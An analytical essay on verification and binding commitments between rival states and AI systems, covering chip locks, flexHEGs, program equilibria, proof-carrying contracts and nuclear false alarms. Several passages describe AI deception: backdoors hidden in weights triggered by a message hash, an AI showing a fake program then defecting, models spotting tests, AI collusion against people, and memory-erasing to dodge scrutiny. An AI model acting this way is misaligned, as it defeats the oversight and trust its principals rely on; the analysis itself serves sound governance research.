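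In 1987 the engineer K. Eric Drexler described active shields, weapons with built-in limits on offensive use. Such a weapon would stay locked unless a program classified its sensor data as showing an attack on its owner. Automatic degradation punishes a first strike, whereas a working shield would prevent the weapon from being used for one. Patell and Guest think even imperfect shields could help if A's leaders expected that retaliation would probably work and a first strike would probably fail.

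B would need to know that the locks were real, that A could not remove them, and that A was not building other weapons without them. B's safety also depends on how many unlocked weapons A has left. If A has 1,000 missiles and needs 300 to disarm B, A would have to lock more than 700 to protect B. Locking 600 would leave 400, which is enough to disarm B.

Some shields might use AI to make the judgment. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, imagine a drone controlled by a language model that A has verifiably trained to refuse offensive missions, though they class this among their most speculative ideas. It is unclear what counts as offensive, since A might call it self-defense to destroy a missile on B's territory that was about to launch. A could also swap the drone's chip for an unrestricted one when war began, and nobody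 has a reliable way to prevent that.

### Faking an attack and hiding one

All three mechanisms depend on a judgment about whether an attack has happened, and each side would gain from a different mistake.

| | How A, the owner, could cheat | How B could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in country C | Hide its strike, or take the chips back by force | Frame A, so that C seizes the chips |
| Automatic degradation | Hide its strike, or disconnect the device | Fake a strike by A, so that A loses its assets |
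| Active shield | Fake an attack on itself, so that its weapons unlock | Hide a real attack, so that A's weapons stay locked |

Whether it is easier to fake an attack or to hide one depends on the kind of evidence. If the mechanism waits for a cryptographically signed message, an enemy can jam the message much more easily than forge it. Patell and Guest suggest that with radar or earthquake sensors, creating a false signal may be easier than hiding every trace of a real attack. Signed messages would therefore protect A from a false trigger of automatic degradation, but make it easier for A to block a real trigger. Physical sensors would make it harder for B to keep A's shield locked during an attack, but easier for A to unlock it by faking an attack. Requiring more sensors to agree makes an attack harder to fake but easier to hide, as with a panel of arbitrators.

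This also makes negotiation difficult, because each side will argue for the test that it secretly knows how to fool.

A geofence, which disables a weapon outside an agreed area, is easier to agree on than a rule such as "no first strike". The weapon's computer only has to determine its own location, rather than whether a war has begun and who began it. Both sides can define the area on a map and test the device beforehand. B could still feed the weapon false satellite signals, but the weapon could check them against its own motion sensors.

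However, a geofence is a much weaker promise. Patell and Guest's example is a Minuteman III, an American nuclear missile, that disables itself on entering an adversary's airspace. That missile could not be used to strike first or to retaliate, so it would no longer deter anything. Geofences look more useful for weapons that threaten the other side's ability to retaliate. For example, A could bar its submarine-hunting drones from the waters where B's missile submarines patrol, though B would have to reveal roughly where those waters are. A geofence would not prevent a cyberattack.

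### Two precedents

In 1962 President Kennedy ordered permissive action links for American nuclear weapons in Europe, some of which were in the hands of allied forces. These locks prevent a weapon from being armed without the right code, and later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. They show that a military will accept a device that could stop its own weapons from working. But the American government holds the codes, so the locks restrain a rogue officer, a thief or an ally and do not stop the president from ordering a first strike. An active shield would need a lock that the government itself could not open, even though it owns the weapon and employs the engineers who built it.

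The closest precedent for an automatic penalty is the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which Iran limited its nuclear program and the United Nations lifted sanctions. If any participant notified the Security Council that Iran was seriously breaking its obligations, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that decision, so Russia and China could not use their vetoes to protect Iran, as they can when the Council votes on new sanctions.

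Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback in August 2025. In September, a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted and a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay each received only four of the Security Council's fifteen votes, and the sanctions returned at the end of the month. The rule worked as its designers intended, but Iran, Russia and China declared the result legally void and refused to recognize it. The threat of an automatic penalty had also not prevented military attacks, since Israel and the United States had already bombed Iran's nuclear sites.

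The snapback changed what the law required, but governments still had to carry it out. Automatic degradation is supposed to remove that step by acting on the assets directly. The snapback also needed only a complaint, not proof of a violation. That may be tolerable for sanctions, which the Council can lift, but it would be reckless for a device that destroys data centers. Patell and Guest are unsure whether such a device should have an override like the Council's vote. A dominant state might use an override to force its way out of the punishment, but without one nobody could stop a disastrous mistake.

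### Locking the AI itself

A could train its AI models to respect other countries' sovereignty, and write this into the published document that sets out how they should behave. Patell and Guest see some value in this as a signal. But it would do little to hold A to its promise, because developers can't yet make models refuse requests reliably, and anyone who has a model's weights, as A does, can easily train the refusals away.

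Software outside the model could enforce the rule instead. In *Regulating AGI*, Omohundro proposes "provable contracts", a generalization of smart contracts in which software around an AI system checks each proposed action against mathematically precise rules before allowing it. But Omohundro stresses that the checking hardware must be secure, and that hardware is much harder to protect from someone who physically has it. Between rivals, A would have the hardware.

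Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are an attempt to solve this problem. In the design that Petrie and colleagues describe, each AI chip would work as follows:

1. A tamper-proof case encloses the AI chip and a small "guarantee processor", which sits between the chip and the outside world and can read everything that goes in or out.
2. The participating states agree on rules and sign them cryptographically. The processor accepts only rules that carry the required signatures.
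3. The processor blocks any computation that would break the rules, such as a training run above an agreed size.
4. If anyone tampers with the case, the device erases its secret keys. It can also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.
5. The rules expire after, say, three months, so owners have to install the latest version.

A chip like this can't enforce "no first strike", because its computations don't reveal what people will do with the results. The search for flaws in a computer network looks the same whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them. The chip could more easily cap the computing used in training, although better algorithms would keep increasing what A could do under the cap. It could also require B's approval for A's largest training runs, but that would give B a veto over A's AI industry.

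Aarne and Petrie expect the leader, A, and the laggard, B, to want different rules. A would rather keep its lead and promise not to build anything that threatens B's nuclear forces. B would want to limit A's lead from the start, because it would worry that by the time an unforeseen weapon appeared, it would be too far behind to object.

A more modest version lets each side lock its own chips for a fixed period. If A and B each lock theirs for twelve months and renew every six, a missed renewal gives the other side six months' warning. Petrie and colleagues suggest the two sides could take turns locking part of their chips, so neither has to trust the other with all of them at once.

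### When a lock is worse than a check

Suppose A secretly finds a way around the locks. B's chips still obey the rules, and A can keep them that way by refusing to sign any change. If the rules expire without a new agreement, A can even shut B's chips down by refusing to sign one. Letting a majority of states extend the old rules would help, but in a group of three, any two could then demand concessions from the third.

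For this reason Aarne and Petrie think that an agreement based only on checking would probably be more stable than one based on locks. In a simplified version of their model, the present balance is worth 100 to A, winning an AI race is worth 150, and losing it or causing a catastrophe is worth nothing. If A has a 75% chance of winning by breaking the agreement first, breaking it is worth 112.5 before counting the risk of catastrophe, and A will keep the agreement if it puts that risk above about 11%. If locks slow B's response enough to raise A's chance of winning to 90%, breaking the agreement is worth 135 before counting the same risk, and A will keep it only if it puts the risk above about 26%.

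Locks would be the better choice if A could gain a decisive advantage before B could react. With near-constant checking, A would need to do this within hours, which Aarne and Petrie did not find plausible in 2025.

### How close the chips are

Petrie and Aarne hoped that flexHEGs would be ready for large-scale use by 2027. They estimated that a project costing $10 million to $100 million could produce a working version, and that deployment could take two to four years if the parts were easy to add to existing chips. If manufacturers had to build them in, redesigning the chips might take one to four years and replacing the older ones another 2.7 to 3.9 years, for a total of roughly four to eight years from when manufacturers start.

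Petrie and Aarne's shortest estimate, one to three years, is for a case that reveals tampering. Such a case is enough to check how A has used its chips. But a state that has decided to attack doesn't care whether inspectors later find a broken seal. To bind A's future conduct, the case has to destroy the chip before A's engineers can get around the lock. Petrie and Aarne treat protection against an openly hostile state as a possible separate project.

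Progress in 2026 has mostly been on tracking chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveyed 20 mechanisms in April and placed enforcement built into hardware among the least mature. Congress has been considering the Chip Security Act, which aims to stop advanced chips from being smuggled to China. The chip industry's trade association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays a congressman's account that Nvidia had privately said it could meet them. On December 1, IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reported that the company would make some foreign cloud providers verify where its chips are. Knowing a chip's location would help enforce a geofence, but does not itself restrict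 what the chip does.

### The succession problem

Locks on today's chips, weapons and models do not cover their replacements, so A can comply with every lock and still escape the promise by building something new.

New chips are probably the easiest to control, because so few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and that TSMC manufactures almost all of those chips. In the worst case, governments could halt production. A state that can make its own chips could still leave the agreement by producing unlocked ones, but this would take time, and its rivals would probably notice.

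The chips that already exist are a bigger problem. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, and hundreds of thousands or even millions have no known owner. If 300,000 of these unlocked chips were as powerful as H100s, they could complete nine training runs of 10^26 operations each in three months.

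AI models are harder still to lock, because they help to build their successors. Patell and Guest consider a chain in which each model refuses to help build the next unless the next has the same restriction. Even if this were possible, small failures would compound. If each model has a 95% chance of passing on the restriction, the restriction has only about a 60% chance of surviving ten generations. At 99%, it has about a 90% chance. The chain also can't stop people from building an unrestricted model without the restricted one's help.

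A restricted model might also invent something that isn't AI. If it improved the sensors that scientists use to track whales, A's navy might use them to find B's submarines. To prevent this, the lock would have to cover everything the model helped to discover, which would block a lot of useful research.

Patell and Guest also suggest having the lock disable A's existing assets if anyone detects A building replacements without locks. This works only if the detection comes early, because A has little to lose from the penalty once the replacements can do most of what the old systems do.

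### Fixing the wrong rules for good

A mistake in a lock becomes more dangerous the more completely the lock binds successor systems. Developers need to be able to correct an AI system whose goals turn out to be wrong, and a restriction that survives every later generation would reduce that ability. Patell and Guest warn that a technology that could make respect for sovereignty permanent could also make a malicious principle permanent.

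The original plan for flexHEGs included limits on future rules, so that governments could not later use the chips for surveillance. Petrie and colleagues concluded that early versions probably could not include such limits. Engineers would have to define ideas such as "backdoor" exactly and put the definitions in a layer of software that nobody could ever change, even to repair a flaw. Aarne and Petrie consider a simpler limit that would allow rules only to be loosened. This would prevent abuse by later governments, but it would also stop governments from adding a restriction when they discovered a new danger.

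Short locks that both sides keep renewing avoid permanent mistakes, but they leave B unprotected as soon as A stops renewing. Longer locks that the participants can change by agreement give B more protection, as long as B is free to refuse a change. But if A gained a decisive advantage, it might be able to force B to sign.

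## Could AI systems bind themselves to each other better than states can?

A state can't show a rival what its leaders are thinking, and different leaders may take over next year. An AI system is software, which another system could in principle read, copy, run or confine. Rival AI systems that negotiated and acted for themselves might therefore be able to prove how they would behave as well as how strong they were. Logicians have shown that this can work for short programs. Nobody has made it work for large neural networks, and no AI system yet acts as an independent power, so using such proofs between rival AI systems is speculative.

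### Six ways to make a promise believable

In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä asks whether AI systems could make binding promises more easily than states can, and considers six methods, each with serious drawbacks.

Mutual transparency would let each system read the other's inner workings. This would be hard with today's systems, which come out of training as billions of numbers that even their developers understand poorly. Early writers on AI safety often assumed that advanced systems would have elegant designs that were easy to read. Leskelä adds that AI systems from different developers might be worse at reading each other than people are, because humans share an evolutionary history that adapted them to living together. AI systems might later redesign themselves to be easier to read. In that case, only the successors of the first powerful systems would be good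 at making binding promises, which might be too late to prevent a first strike.

The rivals could also build an arbitrator together, a much more powerful system that judged whether each promise was sincere. Because all of them would help to build it, none could easily bias it in secret. But it would be expensive, and it would have to keep growing to stay ahead of the systems it judged. Even a large lead might not be enough, since biologists still mostly don't understand the nervous system of a worm with 302 neurons. The comparison isn't quite fair, because biologists have a map of the worm's connections but not the strength of each one, whereas an AI system could hand over all its weights. A bigger problem is that rivals who fear a decisive advantage would have to create something stronger than any of them.

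Networks of trust would not need such a giant. If A trusts C because they share components, and C trusts B because they have a long history together, A and B can make a deal through C. However, such links exist mostly by luck, and longer chains are less reliable. If each link is reliable 90% of the time, a chain of three is reliable only about 73% of the time.

Automatic devices take the decision away from the agent. Leskelä's example is the system that the Soviet Union is thought to have built to launch a nuclear retaliation based on sensor data, with little human involvement. Smart contracts and chip locks work similarly. A simple device is easier to trust than a complicated mind, but it can't encode a subtle promise or adapt to surprises. A clever agent may also be able to arrange its surroundings so that the device never triggers.

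With delegation, an agent sends a representative whose aims differ from its own. A manager whose only job is to keep a company in the market, for example, will respond to threats differently from an owner who wants profit. Delegation works only if the other side can tell what the representative's aims are, and an AI representative may be as hard to interpret as the system that sent it. The rivals could watch the representative's training and use it for a single negotiation, but a more capable system would probably still have to carry out the deal.

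Reputation gives an agent a reason to keep its word as long as it expects to need others' trust later. But if the stakes keep rising, an agent does best to be honest while they are low, even if it plans to break its word when they are high. The extreme case is a first strike that gives the attacker lasting dominance, because the attacker would no longer need others' trust.

Leskelä expects some pairs of AI systems to be able to bind themselves much more easily than others. Much depends on whether it is easier to hide an intention or to detect one, and nobody knows which is easier for systems more capable than people.

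### Programs that read each other

The theory of transparent agents is much more advanced for short programs. It usually starts from the Prisoner's Dilemma, here with the numbers used by Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | A 2, B 2 | A 0, B 3 |
| A defects | A 3, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

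Between rivals, cooperating could mean holding back and defecting could mean striking. Ordinarily both defect and each gets a payoff of 1, although each would get 2 if both cooperated.

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analyzed a version of the game in which each player submits a program, and each program can read the other's code before it chooses. Suppose A submits a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. If B submits the same program, both cooperate and get 2. If B submits anything else, A's program defects and B gets at most 1. B therefore has no reason to switch, and neither does A. This pair of programs is called a program equilibrium. It produces cooperation without a court or a stake, even if the players play only once.

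Exact matching is fragile, though. If B adds a comment to its copy or translates it into another programming language, both programs defect, even though B's program still does the same thing. Two AI systems from different developers would never match. Reading each other's code doesn't guarantee cooperation either, because two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium.

Critch studies a more robust program, FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. As long as its system of logic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so nobody can exploit it.

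It is less obvious what two FairBots do. Each seems to be waiting for the other, so one might expect both searches to fail. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and none of them at first gave the right answer for a valid reason. In fact the two programs cooperate, if the maximum length is large enough. In outline, the argument goes like this:

1. Write a sentence S that refers to itself: "If S has a proof, then both programs cooperate." Logicians have a standard way to do this.
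2. Suppose that S has a proof. A computer can check that proof, which gives a second proof, that S has a proof. Combining the two gives a proof that both programs cooperate.
3. Both programs would find this last proof, so they would cooperate.
4. Steps 2 and 3 show that if S has a proof, both programs cooperate. But that is exactly what S states, so these steps are themselves a proof of S.
5. S therefore has a proof, and both programs cooperate.

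This is the reasoning behind Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. The original theorem puts no limit on the length of a proof, so it applies only to imaginary programs that can search forever. Critch counted the symbols that each step needs and showed that the argument still works for programs that limit proof length, if the limit is high enough. The argument also works for two quite different programs, as long as each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will.

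A program that trusts more, cooperating unless it finds a proof that the other will defect, does less well. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) showed that it cooperates while a program like FairBot, which cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate, defects against it. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, so they must make opposite choices. The FairBot-like program never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects. An AI system that gave its rival the benefit of the doubt could therefore lose even to a rival that would have cooperated if it had found a proof.

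These results describe what the programs would do, but nobody can run them at a useful scale. An alphabet of 50 symbols allows more than 10^169 possible texts just 100 symbols long. Duclaux and colleagues describe the search as computationally impractical and derive the results mathematically instead.

Programs can avoid the search by simulating each other. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that usually simulates the other program's response to it and copies the result. To stop the two from simulating each other forever, it sometimes cooperates without running a simulation. If it does so 5% of the time, a chain of simulations ends after 20 steps on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, and all the others copy it. However, a program that always defects can exploit it 5% of the time. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes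 a problem that arises with more players. With three, each simulation would start 1.9 new ones on average, so the number of simulations would grow exponentially.

Simulation suits neural networks better than proof search does, because B can run a network without understanding it. But B would need a copy of A's weights, which may be A's most valuable secret.

### What zero-knowledge proofs could add

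A could keep its program secret by publishing a cryptographic commitment to it. A would then prove a statement such as "I know a program that matches this commitment, and a formal proof that it never attacks a rival that keeps the same promise." The statement is existential, so in principle A can prove it in zero knowledge. B would learn that the program satisfied the condition, but not what concessions it would accept in a negotiation or where its weaknesses were.

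The blog post *Proof of Collusion*, which is mainly a warning that AI systems might work together against people, sketches a way for AI systems to bind themselves to each other. Each system would analyze its own network, write a formal proof that it would keep its promise, and convert the proof into a form that the other could check quickly without seeing the contents. The author describes the ideas as unfinished.

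B's program would have to accept this evidence instead of a proof it could read itself. Its protection against exploitation would then be only as strong as the cryptography, which is a serious weakness if A is better at mathematics than B.

More importantly, A must find a formal proof before a zero-knowledge proof can hide it. A mathematician may be able to write a formal proof for a ten-line program in an afternoon, but nobody knows how to write one for a large neural network.

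### From short programs to neural networks

Engineers can already prove that a committed network gave a particular answer to a particular input, but a promise not to attack covers every input the network might receive. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens could receive 10^5,000 different messages of 1,000 tokens. A billion tests would cover almost none of them, so A would need a general argument about how the network behaves.

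A could also hide an exception on purpose. For example, its program could compare the hash of every message with a stored value and attack if they matched. Someone who read the code would see the stored value but could not work out which message would trigger the attack. The comparison would look suspicious in a short program, but A might be able to hide something similar among the billions of weights in a neural network. *Proof of Collusion* suggests that B could remove such backdoors by retraining A's network in encrypted form, without learning how the network works. This is very speculative, and A would have to let its rival change how it thinks.

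B could instead test a copy of A in simulated crises that give the copy a chance to attack. But Duclaux and colleagues point out that testing deters cheating only if the agent can't tell a test from the real situation. Current models sometimes can, and a real war would probably look different from most simulations of one.

Even a perfect proof about the weights would not show what A would do, because an AI agent's behavior also depends on its instructions, memory, tools and any later training. A proof that covered all of these would have to describe a whole system of software, which A could change the next day.

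As with test scores, the program that A shows may not be the one that acts. The researcher Nisan Stiennon noted in a comment on *Proof of Collusion* that a dishonest AI system could write a small, fair program, present it as its own source code, wait for the other side to cooperate, and then defect. To rule this out, Stiennon suggested combining secure hardware, audits of chip factories and proofs about chip designs. A smart contract could solve the problem for agreements about money by releasing funds only on the committed program's instructions. It could not do the same for a missile unless the launcher also obeyed only that program.

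Duclaux and colleagues proved that transparency does not help if each side can replace its program with one that looks the same to the other side but acts differently. B's program can respond only to what it sees, so A can switch to a program that defects without changing B's response, and B can do the same. The possible equilibria are then exactly those of the ordinary game, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma both sides defect.

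Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations of eight kinds of program that had partial information about each other. A program cooperated only if it was confident enough that the other program deserved cooperation. In one set of simulations, programs that required 80% confidence never reached full cooperation until the information removed 48% of the uncertainty about which program they faced, and every population cooperated fully from that point on. Programs that required certainty needed complete information. An AI system that could lose everything through one mistake would presumably demand near-certainty. The researchers acknowledge a wide gap between their toy programs and real neural networks.

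Leskelä argues that even if A's mind were completely readable, A could have changed something in the outside world before it became transparent. For example, it could give a separate system control of its missiles, erase its own memory of having done so, and then truthfully prove that it had no plan to launch them. B would therefore need to check A's surroundings and history as well as its program.

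### A gate outside the agent

If nobody can prove what an AI system intends, its rivals could try to control what it does. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) describe a gate between an AI agent and the outside world that checks a formal proof before each action. The idea is similar to Omohundro's provable contracts, but this October 2026 version is worked out in mathematical detail.

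In their main example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to book three nights and obtain a visa. Both sides sign a contract written in a formal language. The agent may spend at most 2,000 euros, may send the passport only to the consulate, and may book only hotels with a rating of at least 7 out of 10. The process then works like this:

1. The agent runs in a sealed software environment, the Airlock, which holds the passport and a payment of 300 euros for the agency. The agent can affect the outside world only through tools that the contract lists.
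2. Whenever the agent wants to use a tool, it submits a proof that the action can't break the contract, whatever the outside world does in response.
3. The Airlock works out for itself what has to be proved, checks the proof, and carries out the action only if the proof is valid.
4. When the agent proves that the rooms are booked and the visa is granted, the Airlock pays the agency without asking the family. If the visa is refused or the deadline passes, the family gets its money back.

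Suppose a hotel pays the agency a commission and the agent tries to book it without a rating. No valid proof exists, so the booking fails. If a malicious email tells the agent to send the passport to a stranger, the attempt to send it also fails. The Airlock doesn't have to detect the commission or the malicious instruction, because it never evaluates the agent's reasons. The agent has to find the proof, which may be hard, but the Airlock can check it easily.

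Ciliberto and colleagues proved that the contract's conditions hold from its start until it closes, even if the agent is malicious, and a computer has checked their proofs. This is a much stronger guarantee than a stake can give, because the Airlock prevents a violation instead of punishing it. But the guarantee holds only if the proof checker and the Airlock work correctly, the descriptions of the tools cover everything the tools might do, the Airlock's records match the real world, and the agent has no other way to act.

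The paper reports no tests with real agents. It lists what an evaluation should measure, including whether agents can find the proofs in time and whether they still complete useful work at an acceptable cost. An agent that can't find a proof can't act, even if the action is harmless. In a fast-moving crisis, a system that had to find a proof for each defensive step might be too slow to defend itself.

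The two sides also still have to trust whoever runs the gate, or the hardware it runs on. They could choose a third party as the operator, or let anyone run the Airlock on chips with confidential computing. But if these chips can't yet withstand a determined state, they are even less likely to withstand an AI system that is better than people at finding flaws.

The written contract may be wrong too. A travel contract could require a flight and a hotel without requiring that their dates match. "No first strike" is much harder to specify than a travel plan, and an AI system planning to attack would search for gaps in the contract.

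### Which parts of a first strike a gate could stop

A gate works best for actions that have to pass through one channel and whose effects can be described in advance. It could stop an AI system from ordering more than an agreed number of missile interceptors, buying chips without locks, or sending a weapon design to an automated factory. It could also block launch commands if the launchers accepted commands only from the gate. If a contract allowed retaliation, one side might fake or hide an attack, which is also a problem for an active shield.

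Cyberattacks are much harder to cover. To approve a message to B's network, the gate would need a description of everything the message might cause there, and B would not want to provide one. The contract could forbid all contact with B's network, but A might still get in through computers in a third country. Banning contact with any outside computer would prevent this but make A almost useless. Persuasion is harder still, because no formula can distinguish an ordinary email from one that would persuade an officer to switch off a radar.

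The gate would not restrict what A thinks about, either. A could design a new weapon inside the Airlock and would need a proof only to build or use it. The gate also could not recall malicious software that A had planted in B's network before the contract began.

Ciliberto and colleagues designed the system for one agent under one contract, with an owner who agrees to confine it. An AI system acting as an independent power would have to move all its operations into an environment that its rival had checked, because a single copy running elsewhere could still carry out the attack. States have an advantage here, because nobody can secretly copy a president or an army. B would need to know about every chip that could run a copy of A, so it would have to search for hidden data centers, just as a state would.

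## Could proofs and locked promises make conflict more likely?

Proofs and contracts can sometimes make conflict more likely, although the case for them assumes that rivals are less likely to fight when they know more about each other and can bind themselves more firmly. A proof can give an otherwise peaceful rival a reason to attack, and a device that makes promises believable can also make threats believable.

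### When a parity test fails

Suppose again that B would lose 20 from a preventive war and 100 from domination by A, so B waits as long as it puts the risk of domination at 20% or less. B initially puts the risk at 10% and does not plan to attack. The two sides then run a perfect test, which fails exactly when A is about to gain a decisive advantage that it would use. There is a 10% chance that the test fails and B attacks at once, so the test raises the risk of war from zero to 10%. If B had initially put the risk at 30%, it would have attacked without a test, and the test would have cut the risk of war from 100% to 30%. Testing therefore makes war less likely between rivals who are already close to it, but can make war more likely between rivals who are not.

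B would want the test in both cases. Starting from 10%, it expects to lose 10 if it waits without a test, but only 2 if the test lets it fight only when it needs to. So B has good reason to insist on the test even though it makes war more likely.

A failed test could also embolden the stronger side. A may have held back because it suspected that B had an equally good system, and the result would remove that suspicion. But A could not locate B's submarines from a gap in test scores, so a careful government would not treat the gap as reason enough to attack.

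The best protection is to set the test's margin far below a decisive lead. If dominance would take a two-year lead and the test fails at a six-month lead, the rivals still have time to negotiate. They should also agree beforehand on what follows a failure, such as a pause in the leader's training, because the leader will be less willing to agree once it knows it is ahead. But a small margin will make the test fail more often, and some failures will cause alarm over leads that were never dangerous.

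### When refusing a proof becomes evidence

B learns little from A's silence if nobody can prove parity, but once proofs exist, B will ask why A hasn't produced one. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that when a seller could prove the quality of a product but stays silent, buyers can end up assuming the worst.

Suppose A's lead over B is equally likely to be 0, 100, 200, 300 or 400 points, and A wants B to think it is small. If A stayed silent whatever its lead, B would assume the average, 200. A would therefore do better to prove its lead if it was 0 or 100. B then knows that a silent A has a lead of at least 200, and assumes the new average, 300. A would now also prove a lead of 200, which raises the average for a silent A to 350, so A would prove a lead of 300 too. Only an A with a lead of 400 gains nothing from a proof, so B can conclude that a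 silent A has a lead of 400. Economists call this unraveling. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) explains that it works when, for every set of leads A might keep silent about, there is at least one that A would rather prove than have B know only that its lead is in the set.

Unraveling would give B a lot of information without inspections, but it would also put pressure on a rival with innocent reasons for secrecy. If A refused to provide a proof because it might expose a training method, B could mistake A's modest lead for a decisive one and attack.

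The process can stop early if giving a proof harms the party that gives it. Suppose the secrets A reveals by proving its lead hurt it as much as 80 extra points of suspicion would. If A's lead is 300, a proof would leave it as badly off as if B believed the lead was 380. B assumes 350 when A is silent, so A stays silent. But if B assumes 400 when A is silent, A will prove the 300. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) gives the general condition: full unraveling remains possible unless a proof would leave some parties worse off than admitting the worst without any harm from disclosure. In this example, the harm from a proof would have to exceed 100 points.

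Unraveling also stops if B can't tell whether A can produce a proof. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) traces this case to work by Ronald Dye in 1985. If there is a 50% chance that A can't prove anything, whatever its lead, an A with a lead of 300 or 400 can stay silent and pass for one that lacks the technology. B would then estimate a silent A's lead at about 243. The present situation is similar, since nobody can yet prove a whole frontier training run.

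A more lasting obstacle is that A may have a stronger model that it hasn't declared. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) gives the example of a hedge fund that hides early losses by pretending it started trading later. If A similarly hid its stronger model, the proof would give B false confidence, which may be more dangerous than doubt.

The example also assumes that A always wants to look weak. A country that is far behind may prefer to look strong so that nobody attacks it, and its refusal could then mean either weakness or strength. For now, a refusal should count as only weak evidence. It would be much stronger evidence if inspectors could also account for nearly all of A's chips.

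### Threats that carry themselves out

*Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) describes a game in which one player has a coin and decides whether to give it to the other, who can then trigger nuclear annihilation. Normally the first player keeps the coin, because nobody would destroy the world over it. But if the second player can first deploy a program that automatically triggers annihilation unless they receive the coin, the first player hands it over.

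The escrow account and arbitrator that could enforce A's promise of peace could also enforce a threat to attack, even though a smart contract can't launch missiles. A would demand territory from B and deposit money that it would lose if B refused and A then failed to attack. If A would lose 20 by attacking and a stake worth 25 by backing down, it would rather attack.

Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach (2021), in *Game theory on the blockchain*, showed that being able to deploy a contract first is never a disadvantage, because a player can always deploy an empty one. The first contract can also depend on the second, so the player who deploys first can punish the other for choosing the wrong contract. In Fearon's bargaining example, where each side could expect 0.4 from war, A could bind itself to fight if it got less than 0.59. B would then do best to accept the remaining 0.41. But B could do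 the same to A, so both would hurry to bind themselves first. If both demanded 0.59 at the same time, their demands would add up to 1.18, more than the total of 1, and they would have to fight even though both preferred a compromise.

A threat can even make a deterrent dangerous to its owner. Landis and Schwartzbach imagine that an enemy can read a British prime minister's secret orders to the country's missile submarines. The enemy has already ordered its own submarines to attack if those orders call for retaliation. The prime minister can then either order retaliation and provoke an attack, or order none and leave Britain unable to deter one.

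A game is "Stackelberg resilient" if such contracts can't change its outcome, whatever order the players deploy them in. Landis and Schwartzbach tested two published designs for holding a buyer's payment in escrow, and only one was resilient. In the other, the seller could deploy an extra contract that forced the buyer to dispute goods that had arrived and lose a deposit. A first-strike contract could likewise be safe by itself but unsafe alongside another contract. A computer can check efficiently whether a game is resilient when it has two players who see every move. Real rivals have secrets and allies, so they fall outside that case, and the general problem is intractable.

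A player can also manipulate an opponent with true information. In *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026), a cautious player judges each move by the worst result it could lead to. The opponent truthfully promises how it would respond to one of the moves. That move now looks safer, so the cautious player chooses it, which raises the opponent's payoff from 2 to 3.

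Leskelä gives some reason to think that verification would help peace agreements more than threats. Checking that another party means what it says usually takes effort. Someone who wants a peace agreement will make that effort, but the target of a threat can choose not to, which makes the threat much less useful. Leskelä also suggests that a jointly built arbitrator could refuse to certify extortion.

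This argument works best for complicated threats from minds that are hard to read. Leskelä makes an exception for simple automatic devices, which suit destructive threats better than subtle agreements. A public smart contract is such a device, and B could hardly convince A that it had never heard of a contract holding billions of dollars. B could announce a policy of never giving in to such contracts, but A would have to believe it. The rivals could also ban contracts that reward attacks, though anyone can deploy a contract on a public blockchain without permission.

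### Penalties that fire by mistake

American warning screens falsely showed Soviet missile attacks four times between November 1979 and June 1980. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) describes the first case, in which software that simulated an attack got into the live display. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, heard by telephone of 250 missiles and then of 2,200. He was a minute away from calling Carter when he learned that other warning systems had detected nothing.

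On June 3, 1980, the US had a false alarm of a missile attack, apparently because a faulty chip that cost less than 50 cents put 2s in place of 0s in a message giving the number of incoming missiles. According to *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), the bomber command's screen showed two missiles and, eighteen seconds later, 200. Within about two minutes, the command had ordered crews to start their engines. The center that analyzed the sensor data found no attack and said so several times, but the last emergency conference did not end until 32 minutes after the first false reading.

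A device that punished the Soviet Union whenever those screens showed an attack would have done so four times in seven months. Even a much better system could punish innocent parties most of the time, because real attacks are rare. If a real attack happens once a century and a false alarm once a decade, ten of every eleven penalties will be mistakes.

A mistaken penalty could also destroy the parity it was meant to protect. If automatic degradation disabled A's data centers by accident, B would suddenly be ahead, and A might suspect that B had faked the evidence. A third country could fake evidence to trigger the penalty and weaken a much stronger state without using military force. The senators who investigated the 1980 alarms worried that an enemy might cause confusion by feeding false data into the warning system.

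The Soviet automatic retaliation system, Perimeter, shows the other side of the argument. Its designers meant it for use when sensors had detected nuclear explosions and nobody could reach the country's leaders. According to the National Security Archive, a few officers in a deep bunker would then launch rockets that sent firing orders to the missiles. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes an account in which a single person made the decision.

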